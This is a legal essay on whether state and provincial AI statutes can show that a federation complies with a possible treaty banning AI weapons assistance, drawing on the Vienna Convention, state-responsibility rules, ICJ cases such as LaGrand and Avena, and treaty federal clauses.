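# State, Regional and Provincial AI Laws as Evidence That a Country Complies with a Treaty

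## Why it matters which level of government makes the rule

National governments negotiate treaties, join them and are responsible for complying with them. In a federation, though, the laws that carry out a treaty may come from states, provinces or regions. This raises the question of whether the country can rely on those laws to show its treaty partners that it complies. Lawyers have dealt with this question for decades in human rights and weapons treaties. It arises again with artificial intelligence because, in the United States, the binding rules for developers of the most capable AI models come from state legislatures, not Congress.

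Suppose the United States joins a treaty containing a weapons-assistance ban, a rule against AI systems giving meaningful help with biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons or with serious cyberattacks. A few years later the treaty body (the organisation, committee or meeting of parties that receives and reviews national reports) asks the US government how it prevents AI models from helping someone build a biological weapon. Federal officials can answer that developing such a weapon is already a federal crime. They can also cite an agreement signed in September 2026 by a number of top executives whom President Trump had brought together for that purpose, though according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) it deals mainly with self-regulation. If the treaty body then wants to see rules that bind the companies behind the models,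 the officials have to turn to the statutes of California, New York and Illinois.

A foreign reviewer could doubt that the three state statutes count as an answer from the United States. Federal officials did not write them and do not enforce them, most states did not pass them, and Congress could displace all three with a single act. Another reviewer might not be very concerned, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters in California, so one state's law may reach a large part of the conduct the treaty covers. Both reactions are reasonable, and which one applies depends on what the reviewer wants to know.

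### Bound, complying, and able to show it

People who say that a country "is in compliance" often fail to separate three questions: whether the treaty binds the country, whether the country does what the treaty requires, and whether it can show that it does.

The treaty's text and the country's act of joining determine whether the treaty binds it, regardless of which legislature passes its domestic laws. Compliance depends on conduct and on the kind of duty the treaty imposes. Some treaties require a result, for instance that nobody on a country's territory gets help with a nerve agent from an AI model. A country with no AI statute could meet that duty for years if its developers happened to filter their models well. Other treaties require the country to legislate, and failing to do so is itself a breach, even if everyone behaves well.

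Showing compliance with a treaty is different from complying with it. A country with careful developers and no statute complies with a duty of result, but it has almost nothing to put in a report. Conversely, a government can report an impressive statute that no official has ever enforced. Most of the difficulty with subnational law (law made by a state, province or region rather than the national legislature) is in showing compliance. California's statute might do a great deal to keep dangerous help from people who would misuse it, and a treaty body might still be unsure what the statute proves about the United States.

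Treaty bodies usually look for an implementing measure, which is a law, regulation or administrative act by which a country carries out a treaty duty at home. Examples include a criminal statute, a licence condition and an order to an inspectorate. Reviewers ask for legislation in particular for practical reasons. Treaties ordinarily bind countries and not companies, so controlling what a private developer's model tells strangers requires a domestic rule that applies to the developer. It is also impossible to observe millions of private conversations to confirm that a model withheld help. A statute is public and dated, and a reviewer in another country can read it to learn who has which duties and the consequences of failing to meet them.

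When a treaty has no inspectors, a reviewer may have to rely mostly on reading countries' laws. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 binds 189 countries and has no independent inspection body (Prior, 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*). UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, runs a database of the measures that countries have taken to implement the Convention. *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (Khotcholava, 2026), also written for UNIDIR, argues that efforts to strengthen the treaty must now cover AI-enabled risks too. A collection of statutes is useful but limited evidence, since it records the powers that authorities have but not whether they have used them.

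### What the law of treaties requires

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), in force since 27 January 1980, sets out the general rules for treaties. The United States signed it but never ratified it. This makes less difference in practice because the US government accepts much of the Convention as customary law, which binds countries whether or not they have joined the treaty. Three of its articles matter most when a federation has to show that it complies with a treaty.

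Article 26 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties obliges the parties to perform every treaty in force in good faith, a rule known as *pacta sunt servanda* ("agreements must be kept"). Good faith rules out compliance that exists only on paper. This could matter in a federation if the national government cited a state's AI statute in its report to a treaty body while asking a domestic court to strike the statute down. The government would then have to explain how it was acting in good faith.

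Under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party "may not invoke the provisions of its internal law as ..." for failing to perform a treaty. Internal law includes the constitution, so a country that falls short cannot defend itself by saying that its constitution leaves the matter to the states, even if that explains why it has no national rule. Article 27 has one narrow exception, set out in Article 46, which lets a country argue that its consent to the treaty was invalid because it joined in manifest violation of a fundamental domestic rule about who can conclude treaties. The exception does not help a government that joined properly and then found its states unwilling to act.

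Article 27 bars a country from using its internal law as an excuse for failing to perform a treaty, but it does not prescribe which legislature must act. If the states together do everything the treaty requires, the country has not failed to perform it. This is why subnational law can count as evidence of compliance.

Under Article 29 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty binds each party in respect of its entire territory unless the treaty or the circumstances point to a different intention. This limits how far state laws can show compliance, since three states with good laws are only part of the United States. How much they leave uncovered depends on whom each law applies to. A law that applies only to developers with offices in the state leaves wide gaps, while a law that applies to any model offered there may in effect also constrain a developer in Texas. The exception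 for a different intention also leaves room for a federal clause, a treaty article that adjusts a federation's duties on matters that belong to its states or provinces.

### Federations, constituent units and preemption

A federation is a country whose constitution divides lawmaking power between a national government and regional ones, so that neither level can abolish the other's share by ordinary statute. The United States, Canada, Germany, Switzerland, Australia and India are federations. The United Kingdom is not, because the parliament at Westminster gave the Scottish Parliament its powers and can legally take them back. The difference matters to a treaty partner because the government of a unitary country, such as the United Kingdom, can normally pass a law the treaty requires, whereas a federal government may lack the power to do so or may have to share it. The European Union is not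 a federation in this sense, but it poses a similar problem because its AI Act splits enforcement between the European Commission's AI Office and authorities in the member states.

A "constituent unit" is a regional government, such as a state, province, region, canton or Land, that has lawmaking powers of its own within a federation. A city council does not qualify, and neither does a territory such as Yukon, which exercises powers delegated by Canada's federal parliament. The subjects that constituent units may legislate on vary a good deal between countries. Weapons treaties often call for criminal laws, which in Canada are the federal parliament's responsibility, while each American state has its own penal code. California might therefore be able to pass a rule that Ontario cannot, so a treaty body cannot assume that the same gap in the law has the same cause in two federations.

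In the United States, federal law can displace state law because Article VI of the Constitution makes federal law supreme. This is called preemption. Congress can preempt state law expressly. Even when it doesn't, courts can find preemption where nobody could obey both laws at once, where the state law obstructs Congress's purpose, or where Congress has regulated a field so thoroughly that it left the states no room. Congress can instead enact a federal floor, a national minimum standard that leaves stricter state laws in force. A country that relies on state law as evidence of compliance therefore risks citing a statute in one report that no longer has any effect by the next.

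### Where the international talks stand in late 2026

As of early December 2026, there is no binding ban on AI assistance with weapons, but people are still proposing one. At a UN Security Council meeting on 23 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggested that countries start with narrow agreements that all could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Amodei also wanted evaluation and verification systems so that states could check each other's commitments.

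The Biological Weapons Convention already forbids countries to develop biological weapons by any means, including those unknown to its drafters, and Article IV obliges each party to prohibit and prevent such work on its territory. A government that lets AI models help amateurs make such weapons is arguably failing in that duty. That argument is reasonable, but the convention sets no standard for models or their developers and does not cover cyberattacks.

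The best-known demand for something more specific is the Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched during the UN General Assembly in September 2025. Its *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025) asked governments to agree on "do-not-cross" limits for AI by the end of 2026, and named engineered pandemics among the dangers. The campaign wanted the limits to be operational and robustly enforced. It later counted more than 300 prominent figures and 90 organisations among its supporters. With less than four weeks of 2026 left, governments have not reached the agreement.

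In September 2026, leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission published a declaration, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which appears on the website of the President of the Republic of Finland. They called for mandatory testing before companies deploy their models, and asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards and "enable verification". The signers included Australia, Canada and Germany, which are all federations, but not the United States or China.

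The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) gave the first list of signers, with six governments and ten companies. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The signers promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with particular attention to cyber and CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) misuse. The declaration treats help with weapons as a risk to mitigate but does not prohibit anything. It is a political declaration rather than a treaty, and chief executives signed it alongside prime ministers.

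In the Paris text, the signers commit themselves to safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", but the text does not settle whether a provincial or state regulator would count as one. This could matter to Canada, the only clear federation on the list. The published versions also differ on verification, which matters for proof. The Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include it among the areas where the signers want immediate results, but the Canadian version omits the word.

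Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year and to set up independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that this meant common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate and verify risks. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), which covers that speech, uses the words "legally binding" for a different proposal, an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. So even the framework Guterres wants by late 2027 might not be a treaty.

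The American position is the largest obstacle, at least for now. At the September meeting of the Security Council, the United States rejected international AI controls while China called for shared governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). The United States has been more willing to deal with China directly. The two governments agreed that month on a channel for AI-related incidents, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026). In November, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions, but *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither side had explained how this would work. Neither agreement covers what AI models may tell private users about weapons.

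Some experts doubt that a formal agreement is near. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, argues that a deal needs a shared sense of threat, a shared wish to act on it and a small number of parties, and that a deal without China would be worth little. Lewis wrote in August, before the incident channel, and the claim that China seems unwilling to engage seriously now looks somewhat too strong. The broader point about formal agreements has held up so far. Lewis would rather ask what should supplement existing agreements such as the Biological Weapons Convention, and thinks that legislation can help only if it makes American proposals more credible. If that is right, domestic AI law has a diplomatic use before any treaty exists, and it matters whether other governments regard a California law as an American commitment.

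The question of proof can be answered more firmly for existing treaties than for a possible one. The law of state responsibility, federal clauses and the reporting practice of weapons treaties are already in operation, and outside reviewers have already judged subnational laws under existing treaties. It is less certain how well the three American statutes would prove compliance with a weapons-assistance ban, what preemption would do to that proof, or how a reviewer would regard the EU's division of enforcement. The laws exist, but nobody has yet adopted the treaty text they would be measured against, and its drafters could change the answer with one sentence, for example by requiring every party to legislate at the national level.

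## The national government answers for its states, but cannot always compel them

When officials in a state or province do something that a treaty forbids, other countries can hold the national government responsible, and hardly anyone disputes this rule. But whether the national government can make the state or province stop depends on the country's constitution, and the United States, Australia and Canada have each settled that question differently.

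### Whose conduct counts as the country's

The usual statement of the rule is Article 4 of the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001). The Commission is a group of lawyers whom the UN General Assembly elects to write down and develop international law. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, regards the rule in Article 4 as customary law, although the articles are not a treaty.

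Under Article 4, the conduct of any organ of a country is an act of that country. This applies whether the organ legislates, governs or judges, however senior it is, and whether it belongs to the central government or to a "territorial unit". That term is broader than "constituent unit" because it also covers city councils and autonomous regions. The International Law Commission cites a 1951 decision about a decree issued by the region of Sicily, which held that Italy was responsible for carrying out its peace treaty "even for Sicily", whatever autonomy Sicily had under Italian law. Governments had already accepted the principle before a League of Nations conference in 1930, when the organisers asked them whether a country becomes responsible for the acts of bodies such as communes and provinces, and all answered yes.

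The Commission's commentary adds that a constituent unit's conduct is attributed to the country whether or not the national parliament has the power to make the unit obey. A claims commission had already held in 1929 that Mexico was responsible for its states even if the Mexican constitution denied the central government any control over them. There are two exceptions. A few constituent units can make international agreements of their own, and the other party may have agreed to pursue only the unit. The treaty may also contain a federal clause that limits the country's responsibility.

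A country breaches a treaty when conduct attributable to it violates a duty under that treaty. Attribution covers the conduct of public bodies, not private companies. If a San Francisco developer's model helps somebody culture a pathogen, that is not an act of the United States. The United States would be responsible for its own failure, however, if it had a duty to prevent such help and did not take the necessary measures. Similarly, a country is not responsible for a mob's seizure of an embassy but is responsible for failing to protect the building. A state statute that required developers to release models without safety filters would itself be an act of the United States, even though the national government did not pass it.

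A country can also take credit, to some extent, for what its states do well. If the question is whether the United States has regulated frontier developers, California's statute is American conduct, and a reviewer cannot dismiss it merely because Congress did not write it. But the Commission cautions that it wrote its attribution rules to establish responsibility and not for other purposes. Article 4 allows the California statute to count as evidence, but does not settle how much it proves.

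### LaGrand and the powers "at its disposal"

Arizona police arrested Karl and Walter LaGrand, two German brothers, in January 1982 after an attempted bank robbery in which the bank's manager was killed. The 1963 Vienna Convention on Consular Relations requires the authorities to tell arrested foreigners without delay that they can have their consulate informed. Nobody told the LaGrands, and an Arizona court sentenced both to death in 1984. When the brothers finally raised the violation, the federal courts refused to consider it under a rule called procedural default, because the brothers had not raised it earlier in the state courts. Arizona executed Karl on 24 February 1999. Germany brought the case to the ICJ on the evening of 2 March, one day before Walter's execution date.

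Within a day, the judges in the International Court of Justice's *LaGrand Case* (1999) ordered that the United States should "take all measures at its disposal" to keep Walter LaGrand alive until the case was over. They noted that the Governor of Arizona had the power to do this, so they required the US government to send the order to the Governor, who had to act in conformity with the country's international undertakings. The Governor let the execution go ahead the same day.

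Germany continued the case. In the International Court of Justice's *LaGrand Case* (2001), the United States defended itself by citing the shortage of time and its character as "a federal republic of divided powers". The judges partly accepted this argument. They said the order had required effort rather than a result, and had not required the United States to use powers it lacked. They still found a breach, by thirteen votes to two, after reviewing what each authority could have done. The State Department had forwarded the order without comment, not even a plea for a temporary stay. The Solicitor General, who represents the government before the US Supreme Court, had told that court that such orders were not binding. The Supreme Court had refused a stay it could have granted, and Arizona's Governor had rejected one that the state's clemency board recommended.

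By including the Governor in that list, the International Court of Justice counted Arizona's power to stop the execution among the powers of the United States. A federal official who tells a treaty body "we have no authority over that" is therefore describing only the federal government's authority, and has not shown that the country as a whole lacks it.

LaGrand also contains an early example of a country offering evidence about how its states would behave. Germany wanted an assurance that the violation would not happen again. The United States described a programme to teach officials at every level about consular notification, with more than 60,000 copies of a brochure, over 400,000 pocket cards for arresting officers, training courses and a permanent office in the State Department. Germany replied that leaflets could not cure the problem and submitted a list of Germans who said that nobody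 had informed them of their rights since the start of 1998. The judges unanimously accepted the commitment to carry out the programme as enough for a general assurance. They accepted it as a promise of continued effort, and no country could have guaranteed the result. A treaty body that asks whether AI developers in Arizona follow a rule today would need more than such a promise.

### Avena and Medellín, where effort was not enough

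Mexico brought a larger case of the same kind, Avena. On 31 March 2004 the International Court of Justice found, by fourteen votes to one, that the United States had breached the consular treaty by not informing 51 Mexican nationals of their rights without delay. The United States had to provide "review and reconsideration" of their convictions and sentences, by means of its own choosing. Mexico later argued that this was an obligation of result, which a government meets only by achieving the required outcome, and the United States agreed.

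In a memorandum of 28 February 2005, President George W. Bush determined that the United States would comply with the International Court of Justice's 2004 judgment "by having State courts give effect to the decision". The Court's *Request for Interpretation of the Judgment of 31 March 2004* (2008) reproduces the memorandum. José Ernesto Medellín, whom a Texas court had sentenced to death for murder, relied on both the judgment and the memorandum. The Texas Court of Criminal Appeals dismissed his application because he had not raised the consular claim in time under state law.

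In *Medellin v. Texas* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court held that Avena was not directly enforceable in a state court and that the President's memorandum could not make Texas follow it. According to the Congressional Research Service, Chief Justice Roberts wrote for a majority of five that neither document was federal law capable of displacing Texas's procedural rules. The Court distinguished self-executing treaties, which courts can apply as they stand, from treaties that need a statute first. Under the UN Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with the ICJ's decisions, and the majority read this as a promise that the political branches would act later. The U.S. Supreme Court (2008) noted that the executive branch had itself always maintained that the relevant treaties created no domestically enforceable law. A president could not turn such a treaty into binding domestic law alone, because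 lawmaking belongs to Congress.

The United States was still bound by Avena. The justices accepted that the judgment was an international obligation, and said the country could meet it if Congress passed a statute or Texas complied voluntarily. Mexico went back to the International Court of Justice, where the American lawyers admitted that their efforts had "fallen short" and described the domestic constraints on the federal government. The Secretary of State and the Attorney General had just written to the Governor of Texas to ask for help. On 16 July 2008 that court ordered the United States to take "all measures necessary" to prevent the execution of Medellín and four other men. Texas executed Medellín on 5 August. The International Court of Justice's *Judgment of 19 January 2009* (2009) repeated that domestic law could not relieve a country of its duties under the court's judgments, and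 found that the execution had breached the July order. Bills in Congress to implement Avena failed in 2008 and 2011.

Some states acted differently from Texas. By Mexico's count in 2008, one state court had provided the required review, and Arkansas had reduced a death sentence to life imprisonment in exchange for the prisoner giving up the right to review. The United States claimed that several prisoners had received review. On either count, voluntary action by the states produced compliance in some cases but not in others.

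Under Medellín, joining a treaty on AI models would change little inside the United States until Congress acted. A weapons-assistance ban that required governments to regulate private developers would almost certainly not be self-executing. A president who had signed the treaty could ask Texas to adopt rules for developers or California to keep the rules it has, but could not order either state to do so.

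The American lawyers also argued in 2008 that Texas's conduct did not show how the United States understood the judgment, because only the executive branch speaks for the country abroad. They accepted that a state's acts could make the United States responsible. At that preliminary stage the International Court of Justice was not entirely convinced, and saw an apparent disagreement over whether all federal and state authorities shared the executive's view. The argument still seems right within its limits. A California statute is American conduct, but California's legislature cannot tell other countries what the United States takes a treaty to mean. The State Department has to adopt the statute as the American answer for it to serve as one.

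### What joining a treaty adds to national power

*Medellín* shows only that the President could not control the states on his own. Congress has had ample power to pass laws to implement treaties since *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), so the case does not prove that the federal government cannot control its states.

That case was about migratory birds. Congress had passed a law in 1913 to protect them, and two federal trial courts held it unconstitutional because the Constitution gave Congress no power over wild birds within a state. In 1916 the United States made a treaty with Great Britain, acting for Canada, in which both sides promised to protect the birds. Congress then passed a statute to carry out the treaty, and Missouri sued to stop a federal game warden, Ray Holland, from enforcing it. The Supreme Court ruled against Missouri, seven to two. Justice Holmes reasoned that if the treaty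 was valid, a statute that was necessary and proper to carry it out was valid too, even if Congress could not have passed the same statute without the treaty. The decision still stands, although the Court read a treaty statute narrowly in *Bond v. United States* (2014).

Congress may not need the treaty power for a weapons-assistance ban, because it can regulate interstate commerce and frontier models are commercial products that developers offer across state lines. It could fall back on *Missouri v. Holland* for conduct that the commerce power might not reach, such as a hobbyist removing the safety training from a downloaded model and giving it to a neighbour for free. The United States therefore could not plausibly tell a treaty body that its constitution prevents a national rule.

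The one real limit on federal power here comes from *Printz v. United States* (1997) and *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), in which the Supreme Court held that Congress may neither make state officials run a federal programme nor tell state legislatures what to enact. Congress can impose duties on developers directly and displace California's law, but it cannot order Texas to copy that law or a state attorney general to enforce a federal one. Lawyers still argue over whether a treaty would loosen this restriction. For now, a federal government that wanted matching laws in all fifty states would have to persuade or pay the states, and would probably find it simpler to pass a federal law.

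Australia reached a similar position in 1983. Tasmania's electricity authority planned to dam the Gordon River below its junction with the Franklin, in a wilderness that had just joined the World Heritage List under a 1972 UNESCO treaty. The federal parliament passed a statute to stop the dam, and Tasmania argued that land and rivers were state matters. In *Commonwealth v. Tasmania* (the Tasmanian Dam case), the High Court upheld the core of the federal scheme by four votes to three but struck down some provisions. The Australian constitution lets the federal parliament legislate on "external affairs", and the majority held that this includes carrying out a treaty on any subject, as long as the statute is reasonably appropriate and adapted to that end. The federal parliament could therefore legislate nationally to carry out an AI treaty, provided that it did not use the treaty as a pretext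 for regulating AI in general.

### Toonen, where a federal parliament stepped in

Australia used this power against Tasmania again a decade later. Tasmania was the last Australian state or territory where sex between men was a crime, according to the Global Health and Human Rights Database. Nicholas Toonen, a gay activist there, complained to the UN Human Rights Committee, the experts who monitor compliance with the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights.

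The complaint required the federal government to answer for a Tasmanian law it disagreed with. Its submission conveyed Tasmania's views to the committee, as the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Report of the Human Rights Commissioner* describes. *Toonen v Australia*, an article in an Australian law review, notes that Canada and Quebec had also made separate submissions in an earlier case, but that the Australian submissions were further apart. The UN Human Rights Committee considered both governments' views but addressed its finding to Australia as a country. In *Communication no. 488/1992*, adopted on 31 March 1994, it found Australia in breach of the right to privacy, named repeal of the Tasmanian provisions as an effective remedy, and asked the federal government to report within 90 days on what it had done.

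Tasmania did not repeal them at once. The federal parliament passed the Human Rights (Sexual Conduct) Act 1994, which barred arbitrary interference with the private sexual conduct of consenting adults anywhere in Australia. Remedy Australia, an organisation that follows up such findings, considers that the Act effectively decriminalised the conduct nationwide. Tasmania changed its own code in 1997. Until then, a reviewer who read only the state code would have found the old offence still there and concluded that nothing had changed.

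Australia was in breach because of one island state with a small share of its population. Every other state and territory had already repealed its law. A treaty on AI models could work the same way if it required a prohibition everywhere. Good laws in the states that host the large developers would greatly reduce the danger, but a single state that protected the forbidden conduct could still put the country in breach.

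### Canada's "watertight compartments"

Canada is the difficult case. In 1935 its federal parliament passed three statutes on weekly rest, working hours and minimum wages to carry out International Labour Organization conventions that Canada had ratified. Ontario and other provinces objected that labour relations were under provincial jurisdiction. The Supreme Court of Canada split evenly, and the dispute went to the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council in London, then Canada's final court of appeal.

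In 1937 the Privy Council struck down all three statutes in the Labour Conventions case. The federal executive can bind Canada to a treaty on any subject, but the power to pass the laws that carry it out still follows the ordinary division of subjects between the federal parliament and the provinces. Lord Atkin wrote that the Canadian ship of state kept its "watertight compartments" even when it sailed into foreign waters. Judges and scholars have criticised the decision for decades, but Canadian courts have not overruled it.

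Lord Atkin also said, in a less often quoted passage, that the federal parliament and the provinces together have all the power needed to perform any treaty, even though Ottawa alone does not. This makes provincial law a much more natural form of evidence in Canada than state law is in the United States. A treaty body that insisted on a federal statute on a provincial subject would be asking for something that Canada's constitution does not allow.

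How much this would hinder Canada under a weapons-assistance ban depends on the form of the rule. Criminal law is federal, so Ottawa could make it an offence to supply an AI system that gives meaningful help with a nerve agent. Its power to require companies to test models, publish safety plans or report incidents is less certain, because regulating particular businesses and their contracts is largely a provincial power. Ottawa could argue that dangerous AI models are a matter of national concern. The Supreme Court of Canada accepted that argument for a national carbon price in 2021, and dangerous models cross provincial borders at least as easily as greenhouse gases do. The argument might well succeed, but a Canadian government that joined a treaty on the strength of it would be relying on a future court ruling.

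### A gap by choice and a gap by constitution

Suppose a treaty body finds that a Canadian province and a US state both lack a rule on the same kind of AI assistance, which the treaty covers. Under Article 4, Canada and the US are each responsible for the gap. Neither can use its constitution as an excuse, which the rule in Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties also forbids.

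Congress could fill the American gap with one statute, so its inaction is a decision, or at least a failure to decide. After a few years, a reviewer could fairly take it as a sign that the United States does not treat the duty as a priority. The Canadian federal government's inaction on a provincial subject shows much less. A reviewer there would do better to ask what federal ministers have done with the powers they do have: whether they consulted the provinces, offered money or a model law, and used the criminal law as far as it goes. LaGrand supports this approach where the treaty requires effort, because the judges looked at what each authority had failed to do with its own powers. Under a duty of result, like the one in Avena, the same facts can explain a breach but do not excuse it.

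A national government with less power over its states or provinces may have more durable evidence of compliance. Canada's federal government cannot easily override a province's law on a provincial subject, so a treaty body can expect to find that law in force at the next review unless the province itself changes it. California's AI law is less secure because the federal government could preempt it, using the same power that would let it correct a bad state law.

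When a federal government says it cannot compel a state, a reviewer should also ask which national body has the power to do so, and whether anybody has asked that body to act. In 2008, the American lawyers truthfully said that the President could not bind Texas, since he had tried and lost, but Congress could have done so.

### Whether full responsibility is fair

Federal governments have long complained about this arrangement. An older treatise chapter, *Mediate and Immediate State Responsibility*, records several that pleaded they had no legal means of compelling their constituent units, though they did not deny their responsibility. Their grievance is understandable, since a minister in Ottawa may have negotiated in good faith and pressed the provinces to legislate, and still have to defend a breach that one province's voters chose. If the rule also makes federations reluctant to join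 treaties, everyone loses some protection.

The standard reply is that no country has to join a treaty it cannot carry out. A federal government knows its own constitution better than its partners do, and it can settle matters with its provinces before it signs. Canada did this with the civil and political rights covenant, which it joined in 1976 after the provinces had agreed. The opposite rule would also be unfair, arguably more so. The federation would get the full benefit of its partners' promises while being bound by only part of its own, and foreign governments would have to study its constitutional law to find out which part. An arbitrator gave much the same answer in 1875, after insurgents in Panama, then a state of Colombia, had seized an American-owned steamship, the *Montijo*. Colombia's constitution kept the federal government out of such disturbances, but the arbitrator held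 that Colombia had to make its laws fit the treaty.

The reply is mostly convincing, but it works best when a government knows the extent of its powers when it joins a treaty, and sometimes it does not. Canada ratified the labour conventions two years before the Privy Council ruled that Ottawa could not implement them. The Bush administration tried to direct state courts before it learned that the President had no power to do so. Leaving a treaty also does not remove duties that already exist. In March 2005, a week after the President's memorandum, the United States withdrew from the protocol that let the ICJ hear such consular disputes, but it still had to comply with the whole Avena judgment in Mexico's favour. The reply also fails for duties that a country never had the chance to refuse, such as those that the UN Security Council imposes on all members.

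A treaty on AI models would be a new commitment, so governments could do this work beforehand. Canada's federal government could accept a treaty that required only a criminal ban with some confidence. If the draft also required developers to test and report, the government would be prudent to get the provinces' agreement first or ask for a federal clause. The United States has less reason to ask for one, since Congress has the power to pass the law.

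## Treaty clauses written for federations

A federal clause changes a federation's treaty obligations, so a reviewer has to read it before weighing any evidence. Without one, a missing state law can put the whole country in breach. Under some federal clauses, the same gap is not a breach, though the national government usually has to recommend action to its states and may also have to describe their laws to the other parties. The clauses vary widely in wording, and one that limits Canada's obligations may barely limit those of the United States.

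### Clauses that ask the national government to recommend

The oldest example is the 1919 constitution of the International Labour Organization (ILO), which allowed a federal government with limited power to make labour treaties to treat an ILO convention "as a recommendation only". Canada could have treated the labour conventions of 1935 this way but ratified them instead, so it was still obliged to carry them out after the Privy Council's ruling.

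The ILO's members rewrote the clause in 1946. Under what is now Article 19(7), the federal government decides for itself whether a convention is better suited to federal or state action. If it chooses the states, it must refer the convention to their authorities within 18 months of the end of the conference session and, if they agree, arrange regular consultations with them. It must then tell the ILO's Director-General which authorities it approached and what they did. For conventions it has not ratified, it must also report on federal and state law when the ILO's governing body asks.

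A federation that ratifies an ILO convention must perform it in full, like any other member, and Article 19(7) does not reduce that obligation. The clause mainly governs what a federation must do before ratifying or if it does not ratify. The ILO can therefore ask for information about provincial laws even when the convention concerned does not bind the country.

Two United Nations treaties reduce a federation's duties after it has joined: the 1951 Refugee Convention (Article 41) and the 1958 New York Convention (Article XI), which obliges courts to enforce foreign arbitration awards. Both say, in almost the same words, that a federation has the same obligations as a unitary country where an article of the treaty falls within "the legislative jurisdiction of the federal authority". Where an article falls to states or provinces that the constitution does not oblige to act, the national government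 only has to bring it to their notice "with a favourable recommendation", as early as it can. Canada would still meet its treaty obligation if Manitoba then did nothing.

In exchange, the national government must supply a statement of law and practice on a particular provision when any other party requests one through the UN Secretary-General. The statement must cover both the federation and its units, "showing the extent to which effect has been given" to the provision. A federal government therefore cannot refuse to describe provincial law on the ground that the provinces made it.

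How much relief the clause gives depends on who has "legislative jurisdiction". In the Tasmanian Dam case, Tasmania argued that a similar clause, Article 34 of the World Heritage Convention, left Australia with no duty to protect the river. The court rejected this argument because the external affairs power put the matter within federal jurisdiction, so Australia had to meet its obligations in full.

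The United States would probably run into the same difficulty with an AI treaty. Congress can regulate most of the subject under its commerce power, so a clause copied from the New York Convention would barely reduce American obligations. It would reduce Canada's much more, because testing and reporting duties may well be a provincial matter there.

### Joining province by province

The 1980 UN Convention on Contracts for the International Sale of Goods (CISG) lets a federation join for part of its territory. Under Article 93, a country whose territorial units have different systems of law on the subject may declare that the treaty extends "to all its territorial units or only to one or more of them". It can change the declaration at any time. If it makes no declaration, the treaty covers the whole country.

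Canada used this option when it joined in 1991. It named eight provinces and the Northwest Territories, added Quebec and Saskatchewan in 1992 and Yukon later that year, and extended the treaty to Nunavut in 2003. For a few months, the treaty applied in Toronto but not in Montreal. Article 93 treats a business in an uncovered province as if it were outside any contracting country.

This is probably the clearest arrangement for a reviewer. The declaration is a public, dated list of the places where the country accepts the duty, and a federal government can wait to add a province until that province has passed its statute. A reviewer doesn't have to guess whether Canada left out Saskatchewan by mistake or because the province has no law.

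A clause that lets a federation join a treaty for only some of its states suits sales contracts because each contract has a seller and a buyer with known places of business. It works less well for a model that anyone can download anywhere. If the United States joined a weapons-assistance ban for California alone, a developer could move its legal seat to Nevada and keep serving the same users without putting the United States in breach. Even excellent evidence about California would then show little about the danger.

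### Reservations tied to federal principles

A country joining a treaty can make a reservation, which is a statement that excludes some of the treaty's terms or changes their legal effect for that country. Some treaties include a reservation written for federations to use. The best-known is Article 41 of the Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime*, usually called the Budapest Convention. The convention requires its parties to criminalize hacking and related conduct, give their police certain powers over electronic evidence, and help with each other's investigations.

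The United States signed the convention in November 2001 and ratified it in September 2006. In a statement reproduced by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, it reserved the right to assume obligations under Chapter II "in a manner consistent with its fundamental principles of federalism". Chapter II requires countries to pass criminal laws and establish investigative powers.

The U.S. Senate's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2003), the President's transmittal of the treaty to the Senate, explains that federal criminal law covers conduct that touches foreign or interstate commerce or another federal interest. That leaves a narrow category to the states alone, such as an attack on a stand-alone personal computer that does not go through the Internet. The United States wanted the reservation so that it would not have to make such attacks a crime as well.

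Article 41 limits the use of this reservation. A federation must still be able to cooperate with other countries' investigations, and it may not use the reservation to exclude or substantially diminish its duties. The federal government must tell the states about the relevant provisions with its "favourable opinion" and encourage them to act. The U.S. Senate document includes a promise of outreach for this purpose and a note that the states would have no obligation to respond.

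American officials could easily accept these conditions because federal criminal law already met nearly all of the treaty's requirements. The government also recommended stating that the United States would "rely on existing federal law" to meet its Chapter II obligations. State law covered the remaining requirements, but the United States excluded those by reservation, so state law never served as evidence of compliance.

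With frontier AI the proportions are reversed, since most of the binding rules for developers are state laws. If a weapons-assistance ban with duties for developers had an article like Article 41, the United States could hardly use it to excuse the lack of a federal rule, because that would remove the main duty rather than a minor part of it. The article might cover a hobbyist who runs a stripped-down model on a laptop with no network connection and shows the results to a neighbour.

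### The Covenant's refusal, and how federations responded

Article 50 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR), by contrast, extends the treaty "to all parts of federal States without any limitations or exceptions". The United States wanted a federal clause when UN members were drafting the treaty in the early 1950s, but the Soviet Union proposed the text that became Article 50.

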